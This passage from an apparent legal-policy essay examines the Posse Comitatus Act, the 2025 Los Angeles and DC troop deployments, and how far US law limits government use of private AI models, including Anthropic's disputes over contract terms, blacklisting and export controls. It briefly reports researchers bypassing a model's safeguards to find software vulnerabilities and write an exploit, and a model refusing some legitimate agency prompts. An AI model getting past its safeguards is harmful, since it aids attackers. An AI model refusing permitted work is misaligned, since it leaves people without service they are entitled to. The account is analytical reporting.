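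The federal appeals court for the District suspended the order on December 17. It thought Trump might well win, because the president "possesses a unique power" to mobilize the Guard in the capital. Two of the three judges also doubted that the District, which is not a state, could bring such a suit. But the panel called it "constitutionally troubling" to send one state's Guard into another without the second state's consent, according to Alabama Public Radio (2025). Much of the government's advantage therefore comes from the District's unusual status and would not apply in Chicago or Portland.

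A different panel heard the full appeal on October 14, 2026, and began by asking whether the president's authority had any limits, according to Arab News' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump's DC National Guard deployment* (2026). By then Trump had extended the mission to January 2029. The city's lawyer complained of troops near ballot drop boxes and in residential areas far from federal property. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December, so the troops remain.

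Government lawyers pointed out that someone has to request the Guard first. Talking Points Memo's *Over a Year into Occupation, DC Fights to Get Armed National Guard* (2026) reports that Judge Cornelia Pillard noted that the president controls two of the three people who may make the request, and called the requirement "not much of a speedbump". Representative Kimmel made nearly the same complaint about tax collectors in 1878.

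### Lending the people

The last route is to give soldiers civilian jobs temporarily. In August 2025 the Justice Department asked the Defense Department for up to 600 lawyers to serve as temporary immigration judges, who decide whether people may stay in the country. They would come in groups of up to 150, for renewable terms of up to 179 days. Some would be civilians, and others military lawyers or federalized Guard members. Five days after the request, the Justice Department opened these posts to any attorney. Temporary judges had previously needed experience as a judge or appeals-board member, or ten years in immigration law.

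Detailing means lending an employee of one agency to another. In *Detailing Attorneys to the Department of Justice to Serve as Immigration Judges* (2025), OLC approved detailing military lawyers as immigration judges, along with a request for 20 lawyers to prosecute minor crimes in Washington. It suspected that neither job counted as executing the laws, because it reads the Act as aimed mainly at physical coercion. But it assumed for the sake of argument that both did, and required the lawyers to do the civilian job full-time, without military duties on the side, and with only civilians supervising that work. It also advised the lawyers not to wear their uniforms.

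Case law gives these conditions some support. In *Khan*, Navy sailors could help stop a smuggler's ship because the Coast Guard commanded them. If a military lawyer takes orders only from civilian officials, a general has little chance to influence a deportation case, and the lawyer looks less like a soldier to the person facing deportation.

The main objection is that neither condition appears in the Act, which forbids using "any part of" the Army to execute the laws. Just Security argues that immigration judges do execute the law, and that no statute expressly lets military lawyers serve as such judges. The lawyers also remain subject to military discipline. OLC answered that military law covers some people who are no longer in active service, and that the Congress of 1878 cannot have meant to count every Civil War veteran as part of the Army. But unlike a veteran who had left the Army,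 a detailed lawyer returns to it within months, and the Army controls that lawyer's next posting and promotion.

In *United States v. Johnson* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed a military lawyer to prosecute a civilian, Paul Johnson, in a case with no military connection. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins found express permission in two statutes rather than relying on OLC's conditions. One statute lets the attorney general appoint attorneys to assist federal prosecutors. The other lets military lawyers assigned to a civilian office perform duties its agency requests, including representing the government in criminal cases.

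Elkins was considering prosecutors, but the second statute is broad enough that the government might also use it to defend the immigration judges. She rejected the idea that a statute must mention the Posse Comitatus Act to count as an exception, so on her view Congress can make an exception without thinking about the Act.

Elkins also found that the appointment violated Army regulations, which limit such lawyers to cases in which the Army has an interest. She rejected the government's argument that the regulations did not matter, but she found no authority for removing the prosecutor, so the finding did not help Johnson.

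### The same moves with an AI model

An agency barred from running an AI model could try similar arguments. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Route | What changes | A counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Military purpose | The place, and so the stated reason | The government makes a data center part of a base, and an agency runs the model there to "secure" it |
| Protective power | The name | The agency runs the model for months and calls it security testing |
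| Federalized Guard | Who takes the government's orders | The government takes command of the developer's own engineers, who may lawfully run the model |
| Guard outside federal service | The formal commander | A contractor runs the model and follows the agency's instructions |
| Detailing | The staff's role | The agency lends engineers to a civilian department that may run the model |

Changing the name would probably be the easiest of these, because defenders sometimes do need to run a model, for example to check that it still works after a repair. Detailing may be the riskiest. OLC saw no problem in military lawyers returning to their services with better courtroom skills, but an engineer who returned to an intelligence agency could bring back the model's outputs or, with enough access, a copy of its weights.

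## Who enforces the line, and what happened in Los Angeles

Four groups can try to hold the government to the Posse Comitatus Act: prosecutors, criminal defendants, people or states that sue, and the military's own commanders and lawyers. The deployment of troops to Los Angeles in June 2025 tested all four.

### Prosecutors and defendants

The Act is a criminal law, so the obvious way to enforce it is to charge whoever misused the troops. Only two prosecutions are known, both from 1879, and both probably ended in acquittal.

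Federal prosecutors answer to the president, who is also best placed to order a serious violation. Judge Charles Breyer wrote in *Newsom v. Trump* that this raised "obvious concerns about conflicts of interest" (Northern District of California, *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief*, 2025). He found it illogical that Congress, reacting to Grant's use of troops at the polls, would have left all enforcement to the president's own prosecutors.

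A later administration could bring charges, since federal law generally allows five years to do so. But a president can pardon subordinates before leaving office, and an officer who followed the Defense Department's legal advice could plausibly deny breaking the law willfully.

A criminal defendant can ask a judge to exclude evidence that the military gathered illegally, but judges are very reluctant to agree, as *Dreyer* showed. Exclusion also matters only when the military's help produces evidence for a trial. Soldiers who block a road or stand beside an immigration agent collect nothing that a judge could exclude. An agency that used an AI model to analyze foreign messages would seldom bring the results to court either.

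### Who can sue

The Act does not let anyone sue for money. A plaintiff can instead seek an injunction ordering officials to stop, by arguing that they have acted *ultra vires*, or beyond their legal powers. Such claims seldom succeed. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, compared them to a Hail Mary pass, a losing football team's long throw in the last seconds.

Another route is to sue under the Constitution. In *Bissonette v. Haig* (1985), the Eighth Circuit let people from Wounded Knee argue that the military's part in the siege violated the Act and was therefore an unreasonable seizure. The court only assumed that their allegations were true, to decide whether the suit could go ahead, though Breyer cited the case as one in which a court found a violation.

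A plaintiff also needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) is the main precedent on standing to challenge the military's activities at home. Breyer recounts that after Martin Luther King Jr. was assassinated, President Johnson ordered troops to help local authorities surveil civilians. Citizens sued to stop the surveillance, arguing that it discouraged them from speaking freely. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they had not shown an actual injury.

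The justices added that federal courts could still hear claims of "actual or threatened injury" from unlawful military activity, and Breyer relied on that passage. The passage is of little use to people who cannot find out whether the military has watched them.

California had an easier case, but Breyer still rejected most of its claims to standing. The state said it had spent more on policing because of the troops. But its largest costs came on June 9 to 11, before the first specific violation it alleged, on June 12, so Breyer could not link the two. He considered "tensions", "chaos" and "fear" among residents too intangible to count. He accepted only that the troops had intruded on policing, which the Constitution leaves mainly to the states. A Los Angeles resident would have found that argument harder to make.

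Standing could be a serious obstacle in AI cases. If a security agency secretly ran a developer's model to sort people's messages, those people would find it at least as hard to show standing as the plaintiffs in *Laird* did. The developer might find out, and could probably show an injury to its property, but it would have a strong reason not to sue an agency it relied on for protection. California did not have that reason, because its government did not want the troops there.

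### The military's own training and lawyers

In practice, the military has mostly enforced the Act on itself. Commanders who refused lawful requests from police before 1981 had little reason to fear prosecution. They had learned that soldiers do not do police work, and their lawyers gave them the same advice.

Officers still thought this way in June 2025. On June 7, the day President Trump called the National Guard into federal service, U.S. Army North, which would oversee the troops, held a staff briefing. William Harrington, a deputy chief of staff who had taught a course on military support to civilian authorities, said that federalized Guard members would lose the ability to enforce the law. Everyone in the room agreed, and Harrington later testified that "everyone knew that the Posse Comitatus Act applied." The commanding general assured him that the troops would not be doing police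 work.

Unlike a lawsuit, this kind of enforcement can prevent a violation before it harms anyone, and it does not depend on an outsider finding out. Its weakness is that the enforcers take orders from the people they may need to restrain.

### The deployment

The protests in Los Angeles began on June 6, 2025, when Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) started a series of raids and arrested 44 people. Some protesters threw chunks of concrete at federal officers, and others tried to break through a garage gate with dumpsters. Over the first two days, the protests slightly damaged two federal buildings, and the court record shows one injury to an officer, hit on the wrist by a thrown object. Breyer found that the local police had kept control.

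Trump relied on § 12406, the call-up statute that the Supreme Court later interpreted in *Trump v. Illinois*, and did not invoke the Insurrection Act. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth federalized about 4,000 members of the California Guard in two stages and sent about 700 Marines. These troops formed Task Force 51 under Major General Scott Sherman. Their stated job was to protect federal property, personnel and functions.

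Every soldier and Marine on the mission received training on what the Act allowed. The slides listed twelve forbidden law enforcement functions, four of them in red: security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control. Instructors told the troops orally that those four were permitted, because the president's order to protect federal personnel and property had created a "constitutional exception", which was another name for the protective power. According to testimony, the instruction came "all the way from the top" of the Defense Department.

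The exception was only oral at first. On June 23 Hegseth issued a memorandum that went further. It allowed temporary detention and "cursory" searches as well as crowd control, and it let troops accompany federal personnel wherever they worked.

Federal agencies had to submit a request each time they wanted troops. On June 10 a representative of Army North emailed to advise them to write "protection" instead of "security", and "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance". The representative added that troops could not perform an activity if the agencies could not describe it as protection. That instruction might have worked as a limit if the department had defined protection, but it never did. Agencies went on to request "force protection" for agents carrying out search warrants.

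The task force responded to 64 requests. Until mid-July, its troops went along on about 75% of ICE's enforcement operations in and around Los Angeles. Other requests came from agencies with no role in immigration. The table shows the main incidents described at trial and whether Breyer counted them toward the violation.

| Place and date (2025) | Troops | What they did | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
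| Wilshire Federal Building, June 12 | A Marine guard | Handcuffed a veteran who would not stop or identify himself, and held him for about 25 minutes | No, too isolated |
| Long Beach, June 13 | Guard members with military vehicles | Blocked a boulevard while drug and FBI agents looked for a man who had thrown rocks | Yes |
| Mecca, June 18 | More than 300 | Formed a perimeter with riot shields near a marijuana farm | Yes |
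| MacArthur Park, July 7 | About 80 | Blocked traffic while federal agents marched across the park | Yes |
| Carpinteria, July 10 | 100 to 120 | Blocked a road near a cannabis farm and turned away a woman with a megaphone | Yes |
| Camarillo, July 10 | About 80 | Kept people and vehicles off the roads near another cannabis farm | Not listed |

In Mecca, more than 140 miles from downtown Los Angeles, troops outnumbered the roughly 200 federal agents, although nobody had identified a specific threat. In Carpinteria, the agents wanted soldiers at the roadblocks because using their own people would have slowed the raid. A busy agency could reasonably want that, but it has little to do with protecting anyone.

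The operation in MacArthur Park, which the Department of Homeland Security named Excalibur, was a "show of presence". The only risk its planners could name in canceling it was that the public might think federal agents less responsive. They originally wanted to hold it on Father's Day, with helicopters overhead and military vehicles on the boulevard that runs through the park. Sherman objected that this would put troops in the middle of a large crowd. Gregory Bovino, the Border Patrol chief leading the operation, responded by questioning Sherman's loyalty to the country.

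Sherman's objection had some effect. The operation took place about three weeks later, and the soldiers stayed on the edge of the park. But Hegseth personally approved it, and the Los Angeles police were to get only two hours' notice. Breyer thought the attack on Sherman was relevant because it could affect the state of mind of the officers responsible for following the Act.

The task force had also trained its troops to report violations, and none is known to have done so. This is weak evidence that they obeyed the law, because a soldier who had learned that traffic control was allowed would have had no reason to report a roadblock.

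### The government's defense and the ruling

Breyer held a three-day trial without a jury in August 2025. The government first argued that § 12406 was itself an exception to the Act. Breyer replied that nobody except the government's lawyers in this case seemed ever to have read the section that way. The Defense Department does not include § 12406 in its list of exceptions, and Sherman and Harrington had both assumed the Act applied. If the government's argument were right, a president who thought tax evasion was widespread could call up the Guard to enforce the tax laws without meeting any of the Insurrection Act's conditions.

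The government's second argument was that the constitutional exception allowed it to send troops out even without a current threat, as a "preventative measure", if federal agents might otherwise be unable to do their jobs. Breyer answered that this exception was not express and would have no clear limit, because safety inspectors and tax agents also face some risk at work. He added that even a valid protective power would not cover the use of troops in Mecca, Carpinteria or MacArthur Park, where they had mostly added numbers or speed.

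The government also argued that no court could issue an injunction to enforce a criminal law against the executive branch. Breyer found that courts had long been able to stop officials from acting illegally, and that California would otherwise have no remedy. The government further argued that any violations were the acts of individual soldiers, but Breyer thought their orders and training disproved this.

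On September 2 he ruled that Hegseth and the Defense Department had willfully violated the Act. He found that the troops had exercised regulatory, proscriptive and compulsory power over the public through shows of force, and that they were so numerous that they pervaded the civilian agents' work. The slides and the email helped prove willfulness because they showed that officials knew what the Act forbade and had looked for ways around it.

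Breyer gave the amount of military help much more weight than most earlier judges had, contrasting the "passive and isolated" help in their cases with a "top-down, systemic effort" that lasted for months. As a result, a Marine who handcuffed a civilian at the Wilshire building did not violate the Act, while soldiers who sat in parked vehicles near MacArthur Park did. The difference would be hard to explain to the veteran who was handcuffed, but it makes sense if the Act is mainly about how a government uses its army.

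An appeals court might question parts of the ruling. The evidence did not establish whether the roadblock in Long Beach stopped any civilians, and Breyer said little about why a show of force is compulsory if nobody has to obey it. The finding on traffic control is stronger, since the Defense Department's own rules forbid troops from doing it.

The injunction barred Hegseth and the department from using the troops deployed in California to execute the laws, and from ordering, instructing or training them to do so. The barred activities included arrests, searches, seizures, security patrols, traffic control, crowd control, riot control, evidence collection and interrogation. Breyer wrote that he was in effect ordering the government to follow its own training slides, without the exceptions given orally. The injunction did not cover Trump, because Breyer doubted that he had the power to restrain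 a president's official acts, and it did not apply outside California. The 300 Guard members still in Los Angeles could stay and protect federal buildings.

### The appeals

The injunction appears never to have taken effect. Breyer had delayed it until September 12 so the government could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit suspended it on September 4. In January 2026, at California's request, the Ninth Circuit put the appeal on hold until it had decided related cases from California and Oregon about whether Trump could federalize the Guard.

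Earlier, in June 2025, Breyer had ordered Trump to return control of the California Guard to Governor Gavin Newsom, but found that the state had not yet shown a violation of the Posse Comitatus Act. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order a week later because it thought Trump had probably acted lawfully under § 12406, and it declined to consider the Act.

By December, the government had controlled the state's Guard for six months. Breyer again ordered it to give up control. He wrote in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Renewed Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that the only check the government wanted was "a blank one". On December 12 the Ninth Circuit suspended the part of the order that returned the Guard to Newsom, but the troops still had to leave Los Angeles within days. Trump ended the deployment on December 31, about a week after losing in *Trump v. Illinois*.

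On October 23, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the federalization had probably been illegal. Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment* reports that a split panel upheld Breyer's preliminary injunction and found a violation of the separation of powers. The judges rejected Trump's claim that there had been a rebellion in Los Angeles, writing that it was not even "a colorable assessment" (quoted in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal*, a 2026 press release from Newsom's office). Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, notes that the decision had little immediate effect because the troops had left months before, but considers it important for future cases.

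The October decision does not appear to have addressed Breyer's ruling on the Posse Comitatus Act, and the separate appeal of that ruling seems to be still pending. More than a year after the trial, no appeals court has decided whether the troops in Los Angeles broke the Act, and Breyer's ruling does not bind other judges.

### New evidence about Camarillo

According to evidence at the trial, federal agents canceled a request for troops two days before the Camarillo raid, then called them in when crowds threw rocks and damaged vehicles. The troops helped form a perimeter. An internal Army review, obtained by an immigrants' rights group through a public records request, suggests that they did considerably more. The group announced its findings on October 7, 2026, in the National Immigration Law Center's *U.S. Military Likely Violated Posse Comitatus Act During 2025 Immigration Raids* (2026).

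According to Raw Story's *Fears rise as leaked report suggests improper use of troops* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the news network MS NOW, the troops arrived without a briefing. The federal agents had no plan, or knew of none, for moving their detainees. The lead agent told the troops that the Pentagon had approved using Guard members to transport detainees in military vehicles. Protesters then blocked the convoy, climbed on vehicles and threw things at the soldiers. Experts who read the review for MS NOW said it strongly suggests that military police from the Guard took custody of detainees and moved them to a nearby naval base.

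Northern Command, which was responsible for the troops, denies that they detained or transported anyone. It did not respond when asked why its own document seems to contradict this.

Transport alone might not violate the Act, as *Yunis* showed, so the important question about Camarillo is who had custody in the vehicles. If soldiers had custody, that would be a clearer violation than any of the roadblocks.

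It is also unclear whether the Pentagon approved. *Defense Secretary Claims Military Mobilized for Domestic Law Enforcement Operation Last Year* (Gillies, 2026), a local television station's report from September 2026, covers a reply from the Defense Secretary's office to another records request. Its headline adds that the mobilization happened "without permission". The operation was apparently one of the July farm raids. If it was Camarillo, the lead agent was wrong about the approval, and the military's system for checking requests failed at its first step.

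### Did the Act fail?

There is a good case that the Posse Comitatus Act failed in Los Angeles. For weeks, the government sent soldiers on most of ICE's operations there, and the instruction that allowed this came from the leaders of the department whose lawyers were supposed to prevent it. No soldier is known to have reported a violation, no prosecutor is known to have brought charges, and the injunction did not take effect. The troops left because of rulings about a statute other than the Posse Comitatus Act.

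The counterargument is that the Act made the conduct provable, and so easier to stop. Breyer had too little evidence of a violation in June 2025 but plenty by the end of August, most of it from the military. He could compare what the troops had done with the list of forbidden acts in the slides. The email showed officials rewording a request without changing the work. Harrington and Sherman testified under oath about what everyone had understood the law to be. Without the Act, the military would have had no reason to create most of this evidence.

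The Act probably also limited what the troops did, and without it they might have done much more. In the operations that Breyer considered, civilian agents generally made the arrests and carried out the searches, while soldiers stood behind them or at the edge. The Marine at the Wilshire building did not question the veteran and handed him over as soon as federal officers arrived.

On balance, the record shows more clearly that violations can be proved than that they can be stopped. The Act helped end the deployment indirectly, through *Trump v. Illinois*, but by then the troops had been in Los Angeles for six months, and the ruling could not undo everything that had happened. *A Year Later* (Angeloni and Tremitiere, 2026) warns that using the military for policing leads to escalation and disillusionment. The proof was also incomplete, because the fast trial gave both sides little time to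 gather evidence. What may be the most serious incident came out fourteen months later, through a records request.

An AI case would probably produce less evidence. Carpinteria's vice mayor photographed the soldiers at the roadblock, and the Defense Department published its own pictures. If an agency ran a model it was supposed to be defending, a passerby would have nothing to photograph. The main evidence would be computer logs, which the agency might control and could try to keep classified. A written list of forbidden acts would still help a judge who obtained those logs, but in Los Angeles an oral instruction was enough to remove a third of the items on such a list.

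## What US law now lets the government do with a private AI model

Current US law does little to stop a security agency from using an AI model it is defending. The Posse Comitatus Act covers some of the people the agency might send, but very few of the things they might do with the model. The laws on intelligence agencies restrict such use only slightly more. The government can also gain use of a private model, or power over its developer, without sending anyone to defend the model. In 2026 it bought access, blacklisted one developer after threatening to compel it, imposed export controls, and asked for early access to new models for testing.

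### The NSA and Cyber Command

The NSA and Cyber Command share a headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, and since 2010 the same military officer has usually led both. Cyber Command takes most of its operators from the services named in the Posse Comitatus Act, and a soldier assigned there is still part of the Army. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department but is not an armed service, and many of its employees are civilians. The Act probably covers service members assigned to the NSA, but it does not name the agency or its civilian employees.

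Defense Department rules fill some of that gap. In *Dreyer*, the court applied them to the Navy's civilian investigators, and a court could reason the same way about NSA civilians who work for a general. But the rules concern help to the police, and they exempt intelligence assistance that the NSA gives under Executive Order 12333.

Even a Cyber Command unit could use a model it was guarding to look for flaws in a foreign army's network, because that is not executing the laws. It would be more likely to violate the Act if it used the model to pick out immigration suspects from Americans' phone records, which would be a search for suspects, like Logan's scan in *Dreyer*.

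The Act could also obstruct some efforts to defend an AI model. If one of the developer's employees tried to smuggle out the weights, the FBI, rather than soldiers, would generally have to question the employee and seize any laptop. If the Act were applied to AI in its current form, it would restrict a useful kind of help but not most ways the government could use AI.

### The CIA and Executive Order 12333

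Congress created the CIA in the National Security Act of 1947, when memories of the Gestapo were fresh. The act's current text denies the agency's director any "police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". Like the Posse Comitatus Act, this restriction keeps a powerful national institution out of ordinary policing, but it does not cover the NSA.

This bar would stop the CIA from subpoenaing a developer's weights, but not from running a model it had bought or one its staff could already reach, because that takes no police power. The phrase "internal security functions" is vaguer. It might limit the CIA's ability to help defend a model more than its ability to use one, because protecting an American company from spies on American soil is normally the FBI's job.

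Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended, sets basic rules for all the intelligence agencies. Under section 2.6, they may provide "specialized equipment, technical knowledge, or assistance of expert personnel" to any federal department or agency, and to local police when lives are in danger. The general counsel of the agency providing experts, or of its parent department, must approve each case. The agencies may also give "law enforcement or other civil authorities" any other help that the law does not forbid.

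Section 2.6 is intelligence law's closest equivalent to the statutes that let the military help the police, and its requirement that a lawyer approve the help in each case might be worth copying. But it covers help to civil authorities, and a company is not one. To help a developer, the NSA could lend its experts to the FBI, which could bring them to the company, or it could rely on its separate responsibility for protecting national security systems. In either case, section 2.6 would not forbid the experts from using the model.

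The order's rules on information are more relevant. They limit what intelligence agencies may collect, keep and share about "United States persons", a term that includes most American companies. Copied weights might count as information about the developer, though an agency's lawyer could argue that they are only its property. The rules also let an agency collect information about a person with that person's consent, and a company that has invited the NSA onto its servers has arguably consented. A careful developer would therefore state in writing what it has not consented to.

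Section 2.7 of the order also lets intelligence agencies contract with private companies without revealing who the customer is. A president can change any of these rules alone. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed the Justice Department's view that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it, and need not issue a new one. A developer might therefore never learn that a limit it relied on no longer applied.

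### Buying a model for "all lawful uses"

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill with little or no human control.

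In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include similar language. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

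A promise to use an AI model lawfully restricts the government little where few laws apply. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by the former CIA lawyer who writes In Re Arkansas, argues that such a clause forbids only clearly illegal uses, and that few uses are clearly illegal because courts have decided so few national security cases. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten guest post by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, gives an example. The government may buy data about Americans from private companies and search it freely, with some phone location records as the main exception. Until recently, people had some protection because reading all that data took so much labor. A capable model could read every message in such a database and score each citizen's loyalty.

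OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The agreement's published terms bar the use of OpenAI's system for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". This is probably the most direct use yet of the 1878 law to limit a frontier model.

The clause includes the Act's exceptions along with its ban. If a president invoked the Insurrection Act, the military could presumably use the model to enforce the law. The clause also does not address foreign intelligence, which other terms cover, and Astral Codex Ten could not establish whether the NSA was a party to the deal. One advantage over the statute is that a company can complain of a broken contract without waiting for a prosecutor. OpenAI also said it would run the model only in the cloud, control its own safety systems and keep its staff involved.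 Those measures might restrain the department more than the wording does, but OpenAI has published too little about them for outsiders to judge.

In Re Arkansas recommends procedural limits instead, such as a company's right to review each new kind of use and withdraw its product. A company could exercise that right only if it knew about the use. In the California case, the judge found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical way to enforce its terms. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see those either. A developer that supplies a classified network on such terms has to rely on what the customer tells it about how the model is used.

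### What happened when Anthropic refused

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would treat the company as a danger to national security, declaring it a supply chain risk and cutting it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

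The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. Willful refusal is a crime. A president who relied on the act would be on firmer legal ground than Truman was in *Youngstown*, because Truman seized the steel mills without a statute authorizing it. The president could probably use the act to give the government priority access to a model already on sale. It is much less clear that the act could force a company to sell on terms it has never offered, or to retrain a model so that it stops refusing requests. Hegseth does not appear to have carried out his threat to use the act, so no court has had to decide.

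Hegseth carried out his other threat, to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on March 3, under two statutes. According to Lawfare, the public record showed only one earlier use of these powers. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

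| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reach | Defense Department purchases for national security systems | Potentially all federal contracts, together with related provisions |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early order | Injunction on March 26 | Request for a pause denied on April 8 |
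| Decision | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government, 2 to 1, September 25 |

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) describes the March injunction, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the April order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against courts interfering with military AI during an active conflict.

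Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In its four-page justification, the department warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had it. She also noted that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, a senior defense official had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "we are very close here."

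The Washington court took nearly the opposite view a month later. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas found it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, and that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation. The worry has some basis even if Anthropic has no off switch, because training can make a model refuse a request without anyone intervening. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Lin found no sign of malice and the company worked with the government to fix the problem.

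The two judgments concern different statutes, so both can stand. The more important difference for AI is over what counts as a risk. CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that § 4713 covers attempts to "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" to include skillfully operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive. It considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She objected that a contractor could now count as a risk for openly enforcing limits in its contract.

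If the majority is right, a developer that wrote an assist-but-not-use rule into its contract could lose its government business for enforcing it. A statute would be safer, because the department could hardly blacklist a company for obeying Congress. The decision may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, since the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

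A designation doesn't give the government a model, and this one was supposed to end the government's use of one. Its force comes from the threat of lost business, which Anthropic put at billions of dollars. Other developers negotiating with the department could see what refusing might cost them.

### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners doing defensive security work. Anthropic received a government order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked for Anthropic or lived in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models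 for everyone.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) identifies the likely basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately "inform" a company that it needs a license. The department has often sent such letters about shipments of computer chips to China. Export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so an export order could block a foreign engineer in San Francisco from accessing the technology.

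The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that older and weaker models could do the same. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were very strong.

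On June 26, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group that Fortune (2026) describes as more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. For a few days, federal agencies were therefore among the few customers the government allowed to use Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model.

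The settlement gave the government continuing influence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lists Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Anthropic also announced that it would give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, lend staff to help with testing, and provide "a significant compute allocation", meaning computing power for government testing and research.

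The law firm Spencer Fane, in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), describes such commitments as a condition of getting the models back. Anthropic presents them partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation. Both accounts could be true, but Anthropic was in a weak position to bargain while its two newest models were switched off, even though it could still sell its older ones. It had publicly called the order a misunderstanding and said it did not meet the company's standards for a fair and transparent process, yet it negotiated instead of suing. Another law firm, HSF Kramer (2026), reports that a customer did sue. The customer, a legal technology company called Legion, said its Canadian staff had lost a tool they depended on.

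Export controls could also weaken a model's defenses. If some of the engineers who protect the weights are foreign nationals, an export-control order might suddenly bar them from the model, and the developer might need a security agency's help to replace them.

### Testing before release

Ten days before the export order, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for the government to examine very capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not impose mandatory licensing. Officials had until August 1 to develop a classified test for deciding which models it covers. According to Spencer Fane, that date passed without public confirmation that they had done so.

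The word "voluntary" is a little misleading after what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". In August, five senators asked the administration what standards it applied and how a company could challenge a restriction.

Testing a model's abilities requires running it. A tester who asks whether a model can break into a hospital's network learns how dangerous the model is, but may also obtain a working method of attack. Anthropic's published commitments do not name its "designated government partners" or limit what they may do with the outputs. The conflict of interest is fairly small if the partner is CAISI, which does not spy on anyone, but it would be larger if the NSA did the testing.

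The Trump administration may be giving security agencies a larger role in AI. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #75*, relays reports that officials wanted traditional security agencies to take charge of national security work on AI and told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) describes a June 5 memorandum in which Trump made it policy to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications". An agency with those instructions would have good reason to look for uses for a model while testing it.

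### The NSA as a customer

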